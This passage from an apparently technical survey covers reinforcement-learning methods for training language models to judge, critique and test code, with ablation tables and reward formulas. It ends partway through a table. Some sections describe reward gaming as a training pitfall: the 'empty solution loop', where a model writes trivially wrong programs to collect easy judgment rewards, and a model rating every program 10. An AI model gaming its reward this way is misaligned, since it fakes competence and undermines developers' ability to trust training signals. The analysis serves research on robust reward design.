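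The formula and the threshold both contribute to this behavior. Without the threshold, if a program has probability $p$ of being correct, a value of $v$ gets an average reward of $pv + (1-p)(1-v)$. This is linear in $v$, so the better of the two extremes always gets at least as much as any value in between. But when the model has little idea whether a program is correct, $p$ is close to 0.5 and every rating gets about the same reward, so the model has little incentive to avoid the middle. With the threshold, a middling rating gets 0, while a rating of 10 gets $p$ on average and a rating of 1 gets $1-p$. An extreme rating then gets the highest average reward even if the model is only 60% sure, so its ratings should not be read as probabilities.

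#### Why two wrong programs never make a pair

The other danger is that the model starts writing empty or trivially wrong programs, which are very easy to judge. If pairs of wrong programs were allowed, the model could rate both at 1 and earn the full judgment reward every time. Singh and colleagues call this the empty solution loop.

The judgment reward is not added to the reward of the program under review, so it can encourage bad programs only indirectly, through the weights that the two tasks share. The writing task would do little to counter this, because when all four programs for a problem fail, their test rewards are all 0 and the writing task contributes nothing to the update.

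V1-PairRL prevents the loop by only using pairs with at least one correct program. If the model writes only empty programs, it gets no judgment tasks and therefore no judgment reward. However, the rule skews the labels toward correct programs, because it permits pairs of two correct programs but not two incorrect ones. If one of the four programs is correct, half of the programs in the permitted pairs are correct. With two correct programs the share is 60%, and with three it is 75%. A model that gives every program a 10 earns exactly these amounts. The rule also prevents the model from learning by judging on problems it can't solve, because those problems never produce a judgment task. Chen and colleagues' filter has the same effect.

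V1-PairRL is less likely than ordinary GRPO to get stuck on a constant answer because the model judges each pair once and its advantages are computed against the average reward across different pairs. A model that rates every program 10 earns 1 on a pair of correct programs and 0.5 on a mixed pair, so the update still makes those ratings less likely on mixed pairs. The signal is noisier, though, because a verdict is more likely to beat the average when the pair is easy.

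Singh and colleagues report that the resulting model wrote better code than one trained on tests alone. They tested the threshold and the pairing rule only as parts of a working system, so their results don't show how much each one contributes.

### What helps a model learn to judge code

*Aletheia* has the most detailed measurements of what makes training on code judgments work. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained critic models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters on 50,000 lists of programs in Python, C++ and Java. A judge earned 1 for picking the correct program and 0 for picking a wrong one, with a penalty of 1 for breaking the answer format. The full method was GRPO with up to 16,384 tokens of reasoning and 16 responses per list. They then removed one ingredient at a time:

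- **Long reasoning.** They started from ordinary instruction-following models instead of reasoning models and limited responses to 4,096 tokens.
- **Negative examples.** They used RAFT, which samples fresh responses from the judge but trains it only to imitate the ones that picked the correct program.
- **Fresh samples.** They used DPO (Direct Preference Optimization), which trains the judge to prefer right responses over wrong ones from a fixed collection made before training.

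The table shows how often each judge picked the correct program, averaged over four test sets. One set resembles the training data, one has programs written by stronger models, one has wrong programs that are almost correct, and one has programs with misleading additions, such as a comment in a wrong program stating that the code is correct.

| Training method | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
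| Full method | 44.4% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| Without long reasoning | 35.4% | 50.1% | 54.3% |
| Without negative examples | 32.3% | 52.7% | 67.2% |
| Without fresh samples | 21.1% | 55.9% | 73.9% |
| Random choice | 32.1% | 32.1% | 32.1% |

Long reasoning helps larger models more. Removing it lowers the score by 9 points at 1.5B and 26 points at 14B. Much of this drop is due to the length limit. With the same limit of 4,096 tokens, a 14B reasoning model scored 62.7%, and raising the limit to 16,384 added another 18 points. Long reasoning also helps a lot on near misses, where the 14B judge scored 44.2% without it and 66.8% with it. This is probably because a judge has to trace a program on unusual inputs to find a bug that affects only a few tests.

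Negative examples add 12 to 13 points at every size. Without them, the larger judges stopped improving during training or got worse. The imitation method's results also depended on how many right responses it used. The 14B judge scored 51.2% when trained on all of them, probably because easy lists produce the most right responses and so dominated the training. Using at most five right responses per list raised its score to the 67.2% in the table.

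Removing fresh samples hurts the smallest judge (1.5B) most, lowering its score by 23 points, compared with 7 at 14B. But the drop at 1.5B comes mainly from unfinished answers. Without fresh samples, only 43% of that judge's responses ended in a readable choice, and the scoring counts the rest as wrong. Of the readable choices, about 49% were right, compared with about 45% for the full method, though the lists it finished may have been easier. The 1.5B judge trained without negative examples has the same problem, finishing 73% of its responses. At 14B, every method produced a readable choice at least 96% of the time, so those differences reflect judging ability.

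Stored responses may be good enough for training a large judge. The 14B judge trained on them cost $7.09 per training step, against $36.99 for the full method, and did about as well on near misses (67.6% against 66.8%). The full method was more robust to misleading additions, scoring 83.7% against 71.1%.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs with different random seeds, so differences of a few points may not be reliable, though the large effects probably are. When they repeated the comparison with another 7B model, Olmo 3, the full method scored 76.1%, the version without negative examples 70.7%, and the one without long reasoning 57.3%.

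They also compared four reward designs, using 7B judges and testing them all on pairs of programs. Training the judge to pick the correct program from a list of two to five worked best, at 80.0%. Scoring two programs from 0 to 10 gave 78.2%, scoring a whole list gave 77.4%, and picking one of two gave 77.2%. On a separate dataset of buggy and corrected programs, picking from a list was again best, at 73.2%, but scoring pairs was worst, at 67.4%. Their pair-scoring formula differs from the one in V1-PairRL, so these results don't test that formula directly. They do suggest that detailed scores are not obviously better than a simple choice with more options.

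All of these results are about judging. *Aletheia* does not measure whether the judges became better at writing code.

### Fresh or stored candidate solutions

*Aletheia* samples fresh responses from the judge, but the programs being judged come from a fixed collection that eight models from four families wrote beforehand. Critique-Coder and *JudgeRLVR* also use stored candidate solutions. In V1-PairRL and the work of Chen and colleagues, the model judges what it has just written.

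Judging fresh candidates gives the model practice on the mistakes it still makes, which change as it improves. These may also be the mistakes it is worst at spotting. *Soft-SVeRL* points out that a model judging its own work has the same biases as when it wrote it, so it may be most overconfident about the answers it finds easiest to produce. A collection written by another model may contain few of the mistakes this model still makes. In joint training, labeling fresh candidates also takes little extra work, since the software has already run them on tests to compute the test reward.

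Stored candidates are easier to control because researchers can balance the labels for every problem, select near misses, and run slow but thorough tests once before training starts. With only four fresh programs per problem, researchers often can't find equal numbers of right and wrong ones, let alone near misses. Stored candidates also prevent the empty solution loop, because nothing the model writes during training can make its judgment tasks easier.

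Singh and colleagues compared training on stored candidates with training on fresh ones. For the stored candidates, the original 4-billion-parameter model wrote eight programs per problem before training, and the judgment tasks used these throughout. After training, each version of the model wrote several programs per problem and chose one by comparing them in pairs. The version trained on fresh candidates solved more problems on all three benchmarks: CodeContests and two editions of LiveCodeBench.

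This comparison supports using fresh candidates when a model will later judge its own work. It is weaker evidence about learning to write code, because the final score depends on how good the programs are and how well the model chooses among them. The stored programs also came from the starting version of the same model, so the comparison provides little evidence about candidates from a different model, as in Critique-Coder, or about a stored collection with balanced labels and selected near misses.

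## Critics rewarded for what their criticism achieves

A model can earn the judgment reward with a useless critique, as long as its verdict is right. Training can instead reward a critique for its effect, such as helping a person find a bug they would have missed or leading to a revision that passes tests the original program failed. Most critics trained this way are separate from the model that writes the code, so their results provide little evidence about whether learning to judge code makes a model write better code. But they help show whether judging code well and criticizing it usefully are the same skill.

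### Critics built to help people

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write critiques, mainly of summaries, by imitating human examples. The critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the results suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge they didn't express in their critiques.

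OpenAI applied the idea to code with CriticGPT, which McAleese and colleagues described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). They trained it by reinforcement learning on human preferences between critiques. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the model's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

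Both projects needed people to write or compare critiques. Later researchers instead had a second model act on the critique and checked the result automatically.

### A reward for successful revisions

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic for code with a method called CTRL, which uses two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder. One copy, the generator, writes a program and later revises it, and its weights never change. The other, the critic, reads the problem and the program and writes an analysis, suggestions for improvement and a verdict. The critic earns a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

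This reward is noisy, because the generator can ignore good advice or stumble on a fix that the critique never mentioned. It is also rare at first, since most critiques from an untrained critic don't lead to a working program. Xie and colleagues therefore trained the critic in two stages:

1. **Imitation.** They ran each program on its tests and gave the critic a hint based on the results. For a program that passed, the hint asked for brief positive feedback. For one that failed completely, it suggested starting again, and for one that failed in part, it included the error message and the failing test. The critic wrote critiques with these hints, and then learned to produce the same critiques without them.
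2. **Reinforcement learning.** The critic wrote a group of critiques of the same program. The generator produced one revision from each, and GRPO reinforced the critiques whose revisions did better than the group's average. (Xie and colleagues also tried PPO, but its extra network gave unstable estimates of how good a critique was.)

The next table shows results on CodeContests after one revision. "Fixed" and "broken" are shares of all programs, so the new pass@1 is the initial pass@1 plus "fixed" minus "broken".

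| Feedback to the generator | Pass@1 | Fixed | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 7.88% | – | – |
| Raw test results | 8.97% | 2.42% | 1.33% |
| Untrained critic, shown the test results | 11.76% | 3.88% | 0.00% |
| Untrained critic | 8.36% | 2.30% | 1.82% |
| Critic after imitation | 8.36% | 3.52% | 3.03% |
| Critic after reinforcement learning | 11.76% | 4.73% | 0.85% |

The fully trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them. Much of the improvement came from the generator breaking fewer correct programs. Only 7.88% of the programs were correct to begin with, and the critic trained only by imitation led the generator to break 38% of these, compared with 11% after reinforcement learning.

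The trained critic also remained useful when the generator revised its program several times. Five rounds raised pass@1 to 16.24%, about twice the starting figure, compared with 9.21% for the untrained critic. The gains were smaller on easier problems, where one round raised the score on LiveCodeBench from 30.54% to 33.21% and on MBPP+ from 77.83% to 78.84%.

Xie and colleagues also paired the critic with GPT-4o, a stronger generator that the critic had not seen in training. Five rounds of critique and revision raised GPT-4o's score on CodeContests from 20.61% to 25.45%. But on LiveCodeBench, GPT-4o did better with the untrained critic (35.54%) than with the trained one (34.11%). The trained critic also tended to recommend larger changes, and the revised programs were slower. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the generator, 16.61% of LiveCodeBench programs timed out after a revision, compared with 10.54%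 of first attempts.

Rewarding successful revisions made the criticism much more useful but hardly changed how well the critic judged programs. Most of the improvement in its verdicts came during imitation. Xie and colleagues measured the verdicts with the F1 score, which combines the share of programs of a given type that the critic identifies with how often those identifications are right. Averaged over passing and failing programs, F1 rose from 61.19% to 68.55% after imitation and to 69.10% after reinforcement learning.

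### Why a critic also needs a reward for its verdict

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) investigated this weakness in mathematics, where a script can check the final answer. One model solves a problem, a critic comments on the solution, and the first model tries again. Reinforcement learning trains only the critic.

They first tried three rewards based only on the solver's answers. The simplest was 1 for a correct revised answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second was the same but subtracted 1 if the original answer was already correct. This shifts the reward for every critique of the same answer by the same amount, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from either version. Both made the critic too cautious, and it encouraged the solver to keep even wrong answers. The third gave 1 for correcting a wrong answer but only 0.2 for keeping a correct one. It made the critic too aggressive,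 so the solver corrected more mistakes but also abandoned more correct answers.

With each of these rewards, the critic got better at recognizing either correct answers or wrong ones, and worse at the other. A likely reason is that the reward often doesn't depend on the verdict. If the solver can't fix a mistake no matter what the critic writes, the critic gets a reward of 0 whether it finds the mistake or approves the answer.

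Critique-RL therefore starts with a stage in which the critic earns only the ordinary 0/1 judgment reward. In the second stage, its reward is

$$r = r_{\text{revision}} + 0.2\, r_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $r_{\text{revision}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is correct and $r_{\text{verdict}}$ is 1 if the verdict on the original answer was right. A penalty also keeps the critic close to the version that came out of the first stage. The table gives results for a 3-billion-parameter model on MATH, a collection of competition problems:

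| Training of the critic | Correct answers after revision | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 36.9% | – |
| Imitation only | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Imitation, then revision reward (CTRL) | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| Imitation, then verdict reward | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Imitation, then both rewards together | 47.6% | 79.7% |
| Verdict reward, then revision reward alone | 47.3% | 77.7% |
| Full Critique-RL | 48.6% | 82.8% |

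The critic trained only on verdicts was 9 points better at judging answers than the one trained only on revisions, but the solver did no better with its help. The two rewards together worked better than either alone. Starting with a verdict stage seems less important, since leaving it out lowered accuracy after revision by only one point. Even that difference may be due to the amount of training, because the full method had two stages of up to 500 steps each.

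Xi and colleagues also ran a test in which software gave the critic the correct verdict on each answer, so the critic didn't have to judge correctness. The solver reached 53.3% with the Critique-RL critic and 50.2% with the one trained only on revisions. So training on verdicts probably improved the critic's advice as well as its decisions about when to give it.

Results with a 7-billion-parameter model were similar on MATH. Critique-RL reached 58.4% accuracy after revision, with 85.2% of verdicts correct, compared with 53.9% and 71.4% for CTRL. Better judging helped much less on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions. The share of correct verdicts rose from 71.7% to 78.1%, but accuracy after revision rose only from 65.0% to 65.8%.

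### Using critic scores to train the coder

The critics in CTRL and Critique-RL can improve a program only by prompting a revision. *ExecuCritic* (Cao and He, 2026) instead uses the critic's scores to adjust updates to the coder, the model that writes code. For each problem, the coder writes eight programs. A sandbox runs them on tests, and the critic gives each one a short diagnosis and a score, which is its estimated probability that the program passes.

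The critic learns from the test results, with no reward for revisions. Training makes the right verdict more likely, pushes the scores of passing programs at least 0.2 above those of failing ones, and teaches the critic to name the type of failure, such as a timeout or a wrong library call. The coder then learns by GRPO with the adjusted advantage

$$\tilde{A}_i = A_i + \alpha\, \rho\, S_i$$

$A_i$ is the ordinary advantage of program $i$, computed from the test results, and $S_i$ is the critic's score, standardized within the group in the same way. The factor $\rho$ is the rank correlation between the scores and the test results within the group. It is positive if the critic tends to rank passing programs above failing ones, zero if there is no relation, and negative if the critic tends to rank them below. Cao and He set the constant $\alpha$ to 0.5.

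The table compares two critics on a group of four programs, two of which pass. One critic ranks both passing programs above both failing ones, and the other gives scores unrelated to the results.

| Program | Test result | Ordinary advantage | Good critic's score | Adjusted advantage | Poor critic's score | Adjusted advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pass | +1.00 | 0.9 | +1.61 | 0.9 | +1.00 |
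| 2 | Pass | +1.00 | 0.6 | +1.15 | 0.1 | +1.00 |
| 3 | Fail | −1.00 | 0.4 | −1.15 | 0.6 | −1.00 |
| 4 | Fail | −1.00 | 0.1 | −1.61 | 0.4 | −1.00 |

For the good critic, $\rho$ is 0.89 and program 1's standardized score is 1.37, so the program's adjusted advantage is 1 + 0.5 × 0.89 × 1.37 = 1.61. The update now reinforces program 1 more than program 2, although both passed, and penalizes program 3 less than program 4. For the poor critic, $\rho$ is zero, so the advantages don't change.

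The formula makes a consistently wrong critic as useful as the good one. If a critic scored everything backwards, giving 0.1, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9, $\rho$ and the standardized scores would both change sign, so their product, and therefore the adjusted advantages, would be the same as the good critic's.

The method doesn't help with problems that the coder never solves. When all the programs fail, there is no ranking for the critic to agree with, so $\rho$ is undefined, and the group contributes nothing even if the software treats $\rho$ as zero. Every token in a program also shares one advantage, so when the critic identifies a faulty line, the update doesn't target that line.

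Cao and He report that Qwen3-8B averaged 48.3% on six programming benchmarks with their method, compared with 44.9% when trained with GRPO on test results alone. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 repository issues, it scored 18.3% and 14.6%, respectively. Removing the critic's term from the advantage lowered the benchmark average to 45.2%, and fixing $\rho$ at 1, so that the coder always trusted the critic, lowered it to 46.0%.

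These figures overstate how much better the coder's first attempts became. The paper describes them as pass@1, but the 48.3% also appears in a comparison where the system runs an average of 7.5 programs per problem. At test time, the critic ranks eight candidates and the sandbox runs the top three. If all three fail, the coder tries again with the critic's advice, for up to three rounds. With a single round, the average was 46.9%, and even that may include the benefit of choosing among candidates.

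ExecuCritic does not test transfer within one set of weights either. The coder and the critic share a frozen model, but each has its own adapter, a small set of additional trainable weights, so what the critic learns about judging code affects the coder only through the adjusted advantages.

### Practicing with feedback and then working without it

A model could also learn from criticism by practicing revisions. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, studied this in mathematics and science with Qwen3-8B. They first trained a critic, which they call a verifier, to give specific feedback. A model often can't find the flaw in a plausible solution, but it can when it sees a correct solution next to it. They therefore used the same model as both student and teacher. The student wrote feedback without the correct solution, and training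 moved its token probabilities toward those of the teacher, which could see the solution. Training also included a judgment reward for correct verdicts.

The verifier was much more useful than one trained on verdicts alone. On hard problems, which the original model solved in fewer than 20% of its attempts, accuracy after up to 20 rounds of feedback and revision was 27.4% with the trained verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one. Training on verdicts alone improved on the untrained verifier only marginally. When the software supplied the true verdicts, accuracy on these problems was still 3.2 points higher with the trained verifier's feedback than with the untrained one's.

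Wu and Raghunathan then trained the model that solves the problems, keeping the verifier's weights fixed. They started from a version that ordinary reinforcement learning had stopped improving. In each training episode, this model attempted a problem, received feedback from the verifier, and revised its answer, sometimes more than once. Its reward depended on whether the final answer was correct.

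The model's first attempts also improved, even though it made them without feedback. Accuracy on the hard problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%. On the hardest ones, which the original model had failed in all 32 attempts, it rose from 10.7% to 14.7%. The same amount of additional ordinary training brought no gain.

Most of this improvement did not depend on the trained verifier, however. The next table combines both groups of problems and compares several ways of continuing the training:

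| Training | First attempt | After 20 rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 23.7% | 30.4% |
| Revisions with the model's own feedback | 29.8% | 39.4% |
| Revisions with the trained verifier's feedback | 31.2% | 43.3% |
| Continuing from the first half of a correct solution | 29.1% | 38.5% |

With its own feedback, the model gained 6.1 of the 7.5 points on first attempts. It did almost as well when it received half of a correct solution instead of feedback. Both kinds of help probably let the model succeed more often on problems it almost always fails, which gives reinforcement learning successes to reinforce. The trained verifier mattered more for later revisions, where it added about 4 points.

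These results show that practicing with criticism can improve a model's unaided work, at least on hard math problems. They are weaker evidence that learning to criticize has the same effect, because the verifier was trained separately and the solver was rewarded only for correct answers.

### Rewards for tests that expose wrong programs

A test is a very specific form of criticism, because it names an input on which a program should produce a particular output. A computer can check whether it distinguishes right programs from wrong ones, without waiting for a revision. In CoVer, by Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, a single model learns both to write programs and to write tests, with one set of weights. (It is unrelated to CoVerRL, which the previous section mentioned.)

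For each problem the model writes 16 programs and 32 tests. The software runs every program on every test, and also on the official tests that come with the problem. A program's reward is the share of official tests it passes. A generated test $t$ earns

$$r(t) = \begin{cases} I(E_t; y) & \text{if } \operatorname{Cov}(E_t, y) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $E_t$ lists which of the 16 programs pass the test, and $y$ lists each program's share of official tests passed. $I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one of these tells you about the other. The covariance is positive if better programs are more likely to pass the test. Without this condition, a test that accepted only bad programs could earn a high reward, since its results would also be informative.

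In one problem from the paper, programs must count the sequences of $N$ whole numbers whose product is $M$. Eight of the 16 programs were correct. For $N = 3$ and $M = 12$ the answer is 18, and all eight correct programs but only one wrong program passed a test with these values. The test received a reward of 0.685. A test with $N = 1$ and $M = 1$ was also valid, but all 16 programs passed it, so it received 0. A reward based only on whether correct programs pass would be the same for both tests.

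The formula has a weakness when there are few programs. The first test earned 0.685, the maximum for a test that passes nine of 16 programs, even though it accepted a wrong program. This happened because mutual information treats each value of $y$ as a separate category. If all 16 programs had different values, any test that passed nine of them would have the same mutual information, and only the covariance condition would separate good tests from bad ones. With simple right-or-wrong labels, the first test would earn about 0.50, but those labels carry no information early in training, when almost no program passes every official test.

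Before computing the rewards, the software removes invalid tests and duplicates, including tests that pass and fail exactly the same programs, and keeps 16 tests. Nunez and Najafirad trained several versions of a 7-billion-parameter model for 350 steps each. The table shows pass@1 averaged over five benchmarks.

| Training | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.18% |
| Writing programs only | 33.51% |
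| Programs and tests, with a simpler reward for accepting programs | 33.91% |
| Programs and tests, with right-or-wrong labels | 34.75% |
| Programs and tests, keeping all 32 tests | 34.27% |
| Full CoVer | 35.94% |

Learning to write tests therefore raised the model's score on writing programs by 2.4 points. A second run of the full method scored 35.33%, so the benefit may be smaller. CoVer also used 72 GPU-hours, against 46 for training on programs only. The extra computation probably does not explain the whole gain, because the version with the simpler test reward also trained on both tasks and gained only 0.4 points. Still, a longer run on programs alone would have been a fairer comparison.

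This is more direct evidence of transfer than the results for separate critics, because the same weights learn both tasks. But writing a useful test differs from giving a verdict, because the model has to work out the correct output for an input, which is close to solving a small case of the problem.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea to agents that fix issues in existing codebases. The model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, first learned by imitating successful repair attempts. Then, during reinforcement learning, it wrote a patch (a proposed code change) and a test with several assertions, each checking one result. The software produced broken variants of the patch, for example by changing a boundary condition, and confirmed they were wrong using the benchmark's own tests. It also collected incorrect patches from the model's other attempts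 at the same issue.

A correct patch adds 3 to the reward. The test earns up to 1.5 more, depending on how many of the wrong patches it detects, and loses points if it accepts a wrong patch from the model or rejects a correct one. Smaller terms reward good working habits, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it. The other terms together can vary by at most 2.6, so an attempt with a correct patch always earns more than one with a wrong patch.

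The update can also give extra credit to individual assertions. Ignoring an adjustment for the type of bug, each wrong patch is worth one unit, split equally among the assertions that detect it. If one assertion detects two wrong patches and another detects only one of them, the first gets 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 units and the second gets 0.5. An assertion that repeats what others already check therefore gets little credit. This credit applies only in attempts that scored above their group's average, and only if the patch is correct or the test detects every wrong patch.

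Mohsin and colleagues compared several rewards on 270 issues from SWE-bench Verified that they had kept out of training:

| Reward in reinforcement learning | Pass@1 | Correct patches accepted by the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 35.2% | 60.0% |
| Correct patches only | 39.6% | 64.0% |
| Correct patches and detection of wrong ones | 40.7% | 72.0% |
| The same, with credit to individual assertions | 43.0% | 78.0% |
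| The same, with a penalty for assertions that reject correct patches | 43.3% | 84.0% |

The last two rows could give the impression that better verification hardly helps a model write code. The tests accepted 6 points more of the correct patches, while pass@1 rose by only 0.3 points, or one issue out of 270. But both versions had already learned to write tests that detect wrong patches. The only change was the penalty for individual assertions that reject a correct patch, so the comparison measures the value of that refinement. (The paper also gives 43.0% and 43.3% for a different experiment, which raised the number of attempts per issue from 6 to 16.)

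Training on verification, with the detection reward and assertion credit, raised pass@1 by 3.4 points, or about nine issues, compared with rewarding only correct patches with the same number of updates and attempts. When Mohsin and colleagues gave out the same total credit but assigned it to assertions at random, pass@1 was 40.0%, so the model seems to benefit from learning which assertions detect errors. Better verification doesn't always come with better patches, however. Reducing the weight on correct patches made the tests slightly more precise, but pass@1 fell to 38.9%.

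Even the gain in pass@1 comes partly from better checking, because the agent can run its own test and revise the patch before submitting it. Mohsin and colleagues separated patch writing from verification by combining the original model with the fully trained one. The original model alone resolved 31.9% of the issues. This rose to 36.5% when the trained model did only the verification, 38.5% when it wrote only the patches, and 43.0% when it did both. About 4.6 points of the 11.1-point improvement therefore came from better checking during the attempt, and the other 6.5 came from better patches, which includes whatever the model learned from imitation.

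## Balancing judgment rewards against test rewards

When one model learns both to write code and to judge it, the two tasks compete for the same updates. Developers can set the balance through the share of judgment tasks in the training data, a weight on the judgment reward or on its part of the training objective, the number of rollouts each task gets, and the point in training at which each task appears. Critique-Coder and V1-PairRL use quite different settings:

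| Setting | Critique-Coder | V1-PairRL |
|---|---|---|
| Share of judgment tasks | 20% of training items | Up to half of all rollouts |
| Weight on judging | Reward multiplied by 0.8 in the first phase | Objective multiplied by 1 |
| Rollouts | 8 per item, for either task | 4 programs and 4 judgments per problem |
| Schedule | Both tasks in the same batches | Both tasks in each step |

### How much judging to mix in

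To test the effect of the share of judgment tasks, Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B four times on the same problems, turning none, a fifth, half or all of them into judgment tasks. The total amount of data stayed the same, so each judgment task replaced a code-writing task.

| Share of judgment tasks | EvalPlus | BigCodeBench Full | BigCodeBench Hard | Aider-Polyglot | LiveCodeBench | Average |
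|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85.2 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| 0% | 84.9 | 40.6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 45.7 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| 50% | 86.5 | 42.4 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
| 100% | 85.2 | 41.6 | 17.6 | 21.3 | 56.6 | 44.5 |

The model with 20% judgment tasks scores best or ties for best in every column, but the evidence that 20% is better than 50% is weak. Most of the gap between them comes from LiveCodeBench, which Ruan and colleagues also used to choose the best checkpoint (saved version) from each run. Without that column, the averages are 43.0 for no judgment tasks, 44.3 for 20% and 43.8 for 50%. The table therefore supports including some judgment tasks more strongly than it supports any particular share. Ruan and colleagues call 20% a best practice, but they tried only four shares, on one model, and report no repeated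 runs. The best share could easily be 10% or 30%, or differ for another model.

The last row is the most surprising, because the model's LiveCodeBench score rose from 54.2 to 56.6 when it trained on judgment tasks alone and never earned a reward for writing a program. Training with test rewards alone gave the same score. Part of this rise may be due to the choice of checkpoint, which favors every trained model over the untrained one.

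The model trained only on judgment tasks still averaged slightly below the untrained model, because its score on BigCodeBench-Hard dropped from 20.9 to 17.6. That subset has only 148 tasks, so the drop amounts to five tasks, and each score has a standard error of about 3 points. The average also counts these tasks twice, since they are part of the full benchmark too. Without the Hard column, the model averages 51.2, compared with 50.8 before training and 51.4 for training on test rewards alone. The finding that training only on judgment is worse than no training therefore depends on a handful of tasks.

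Ruan and colleagues suggest that too much judging biases the model toward giving assessments, while the benchmarks require long solutions. A simpler explanation is that the model gets less practice at writing code. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because the number of writing tasks falls whenever the number of judgment tasks rises. Adding judgment tasks to a full set of writing tasks would help tell them apart, though it would take more computation.

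Judgment tasks that make up a fifth of the data may also provide less than a fifth of the learning, because groups with equal rewards don't affect the update and are probably more common among verdicts than among programs. If 40% of judgment groups and 10% of writing groups had equal rewards, judgment tasks would make up only 14% of the groups that affect the update.

### Why multiplying the reward by 0.8 may do nothing

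In the first phase of training, with responses limited to 16,000 tokens, Ruan and colleagues multiplied the judgment reward by 0.8 to reduce its dominance over the test reward. Under standard GRPO, this has no effect. Let $m$ be the mean reward in a group of verdicts and $s$ the standard deviation. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant $c$ multiplies both of these by $c$ as well, so the new advantage is

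$$A_i' = \frac{c\,r_i - c\,m}{c\,s} = \frac{r_i - m}{s} = A_i$$

For example, if two of eight verdicts are right, they earn 0.8 each instead of 1. The mean falls from 0.25 to 0.2 and the standard deviation from 0.433 to 0.346. The advantage of a right verdict is then (0.8 − 0.2) / 0.346 = +1.73, exactly as before. (The tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator makes the cancellation slightly inexact, but the difference is negligible.)

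The factor cancels because each group contains only verdicts or only programs. If a group contained both, lowering the reward for verdicts would change how they compared with the programs.

Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the dominance of judging rewards that the factor was meant to reduce. Suppose four programs pass 70% of their tests and four pass 90%, while four verdicts are right and four are wrong. After the division, the advantages are +1 and −1 in both groups. Without it, they would be ±0.1 for the programs and ±0.5 for the verdicts, so judging would dominate, and the factor would lower the ±0.5 to ±0.4.

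So whether the factor mattered depends on which version of GRPO Ruan and colleagues ran. Their paper cites the original method, which divides by the group's standard deviation, and says that it computes advantages within each group, but it doesn't print the formula. Training software offers several versions under similar names:

- Hugging Face's *TRL documentation* gives the standard formula, with the mean and standard deviation of the group.
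- verl's *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*, a page from the manual of another training library, describes a switch that turns the division off.
- AReaL's *grpo series* lists versions that use the standard deviation of the whole batch, as well as one that uses none.

If Critique-Coder's training divided by each group's standard deviation, the factor had no effect. If it skipped the division, the factor reduced the judgment advantages by a fifth. Dividing by the whole batch's standard deviation would also have reduced them by a fifth relative to the writing advantages, because both tasks would have had the same divisor. The settings in the released code, which is linked from TIGER-Lab's *Critique-Coder-4B* model page, would show which method was used.

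Even if the factor had worked, it would have changed the balance only slightly. When 20% of tasks are judgment tasks, weights of 0.8 for judging and 1 for writing give judging 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.8) = 16.7% of the total weight. That is like lowering the share of judgment tasks from 20% to about 17%, a much smaller change than any in the experiment above.

### Weights that do change the balance

A weight reliably changes the balance if the software applies it after computing the advantages. V1-PairRL puts the weight on the objective:

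$$J = J_{\text{write}} + \lambda J_{\text{judge}}$$

Singh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1. They also dropped the division by the standard deviation, so an advantage is the reward minus the mean. In their setup, multiplying the judgment reward by 0.8 would therefore have the same effect as setting $\lambda$ to 0.8.

A $\lambda$ of 1 doesn't give the two tasks equal influence, though, because without the division, a task's influence depends on how much its rewards vary. If one of four programs is correct, the writing advantages are +0.75 for that program and −0.25 for the others. If the model rates every program 10, and half of its pairs contain two correct programs while the other half contain one, its judgment rewards are 1 and 0.5, and the advantages are ±0.25. The average squared advantage is 0.19 for writing and 0.06 for judging, a ratio of three to one.

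Another option is to combine both rewards within a single rollout, as Mohsin and colleagues did with weights of 3 for a correct patch and 1 for verification. A constant multiplying the whole reward would cancel out, but the 3:1 ratio doesn't, because both parts contribute to the same total.

The ratio still has no effect when all six patches for an issue are wrong (or all are correct). The correctness term is then the same for every rollout and drops out when the software subtracts the mean. Dividing by the standard deviation then rescales the remaining differences, which come mostly from the quality of the tests, to unit variance. The model therefore trains almost entirely on verification when it can't fix an issue, however small the weight on verification. This may be useful, since the model would learn nothing from test rewards alone on those issues, but it means a 3:1 weighting in the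 reward doesn't produce a 3:1 balance in the updates.

### Longer outputs can get more weight

The balance also depends on how the software averages over tokens. The original GRPO formula (also given in *Loss Types*, a manual page for Swift, another training library) gives every response the same total weight, whatever its length. The alternative is to average over all the tokens in a batch at once, which gives a 10,000-token response ten times the weight of a 1,000-token one.

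Let $q$ be the share of rollouts that are judgments, and let $L_J$ and $L_W$ be the average lengths of judgments and written solutions, including the reasoning. With averaging over all tokens, the share of the weight that goes to judging is

$$\frac{q L_J}{q L_J + (1-q) L_W}$$

For Critique-Coder's 20% share, this gives:

| Average length of a judgment | Averaging per response | Averaging per token |
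|---|---|---|
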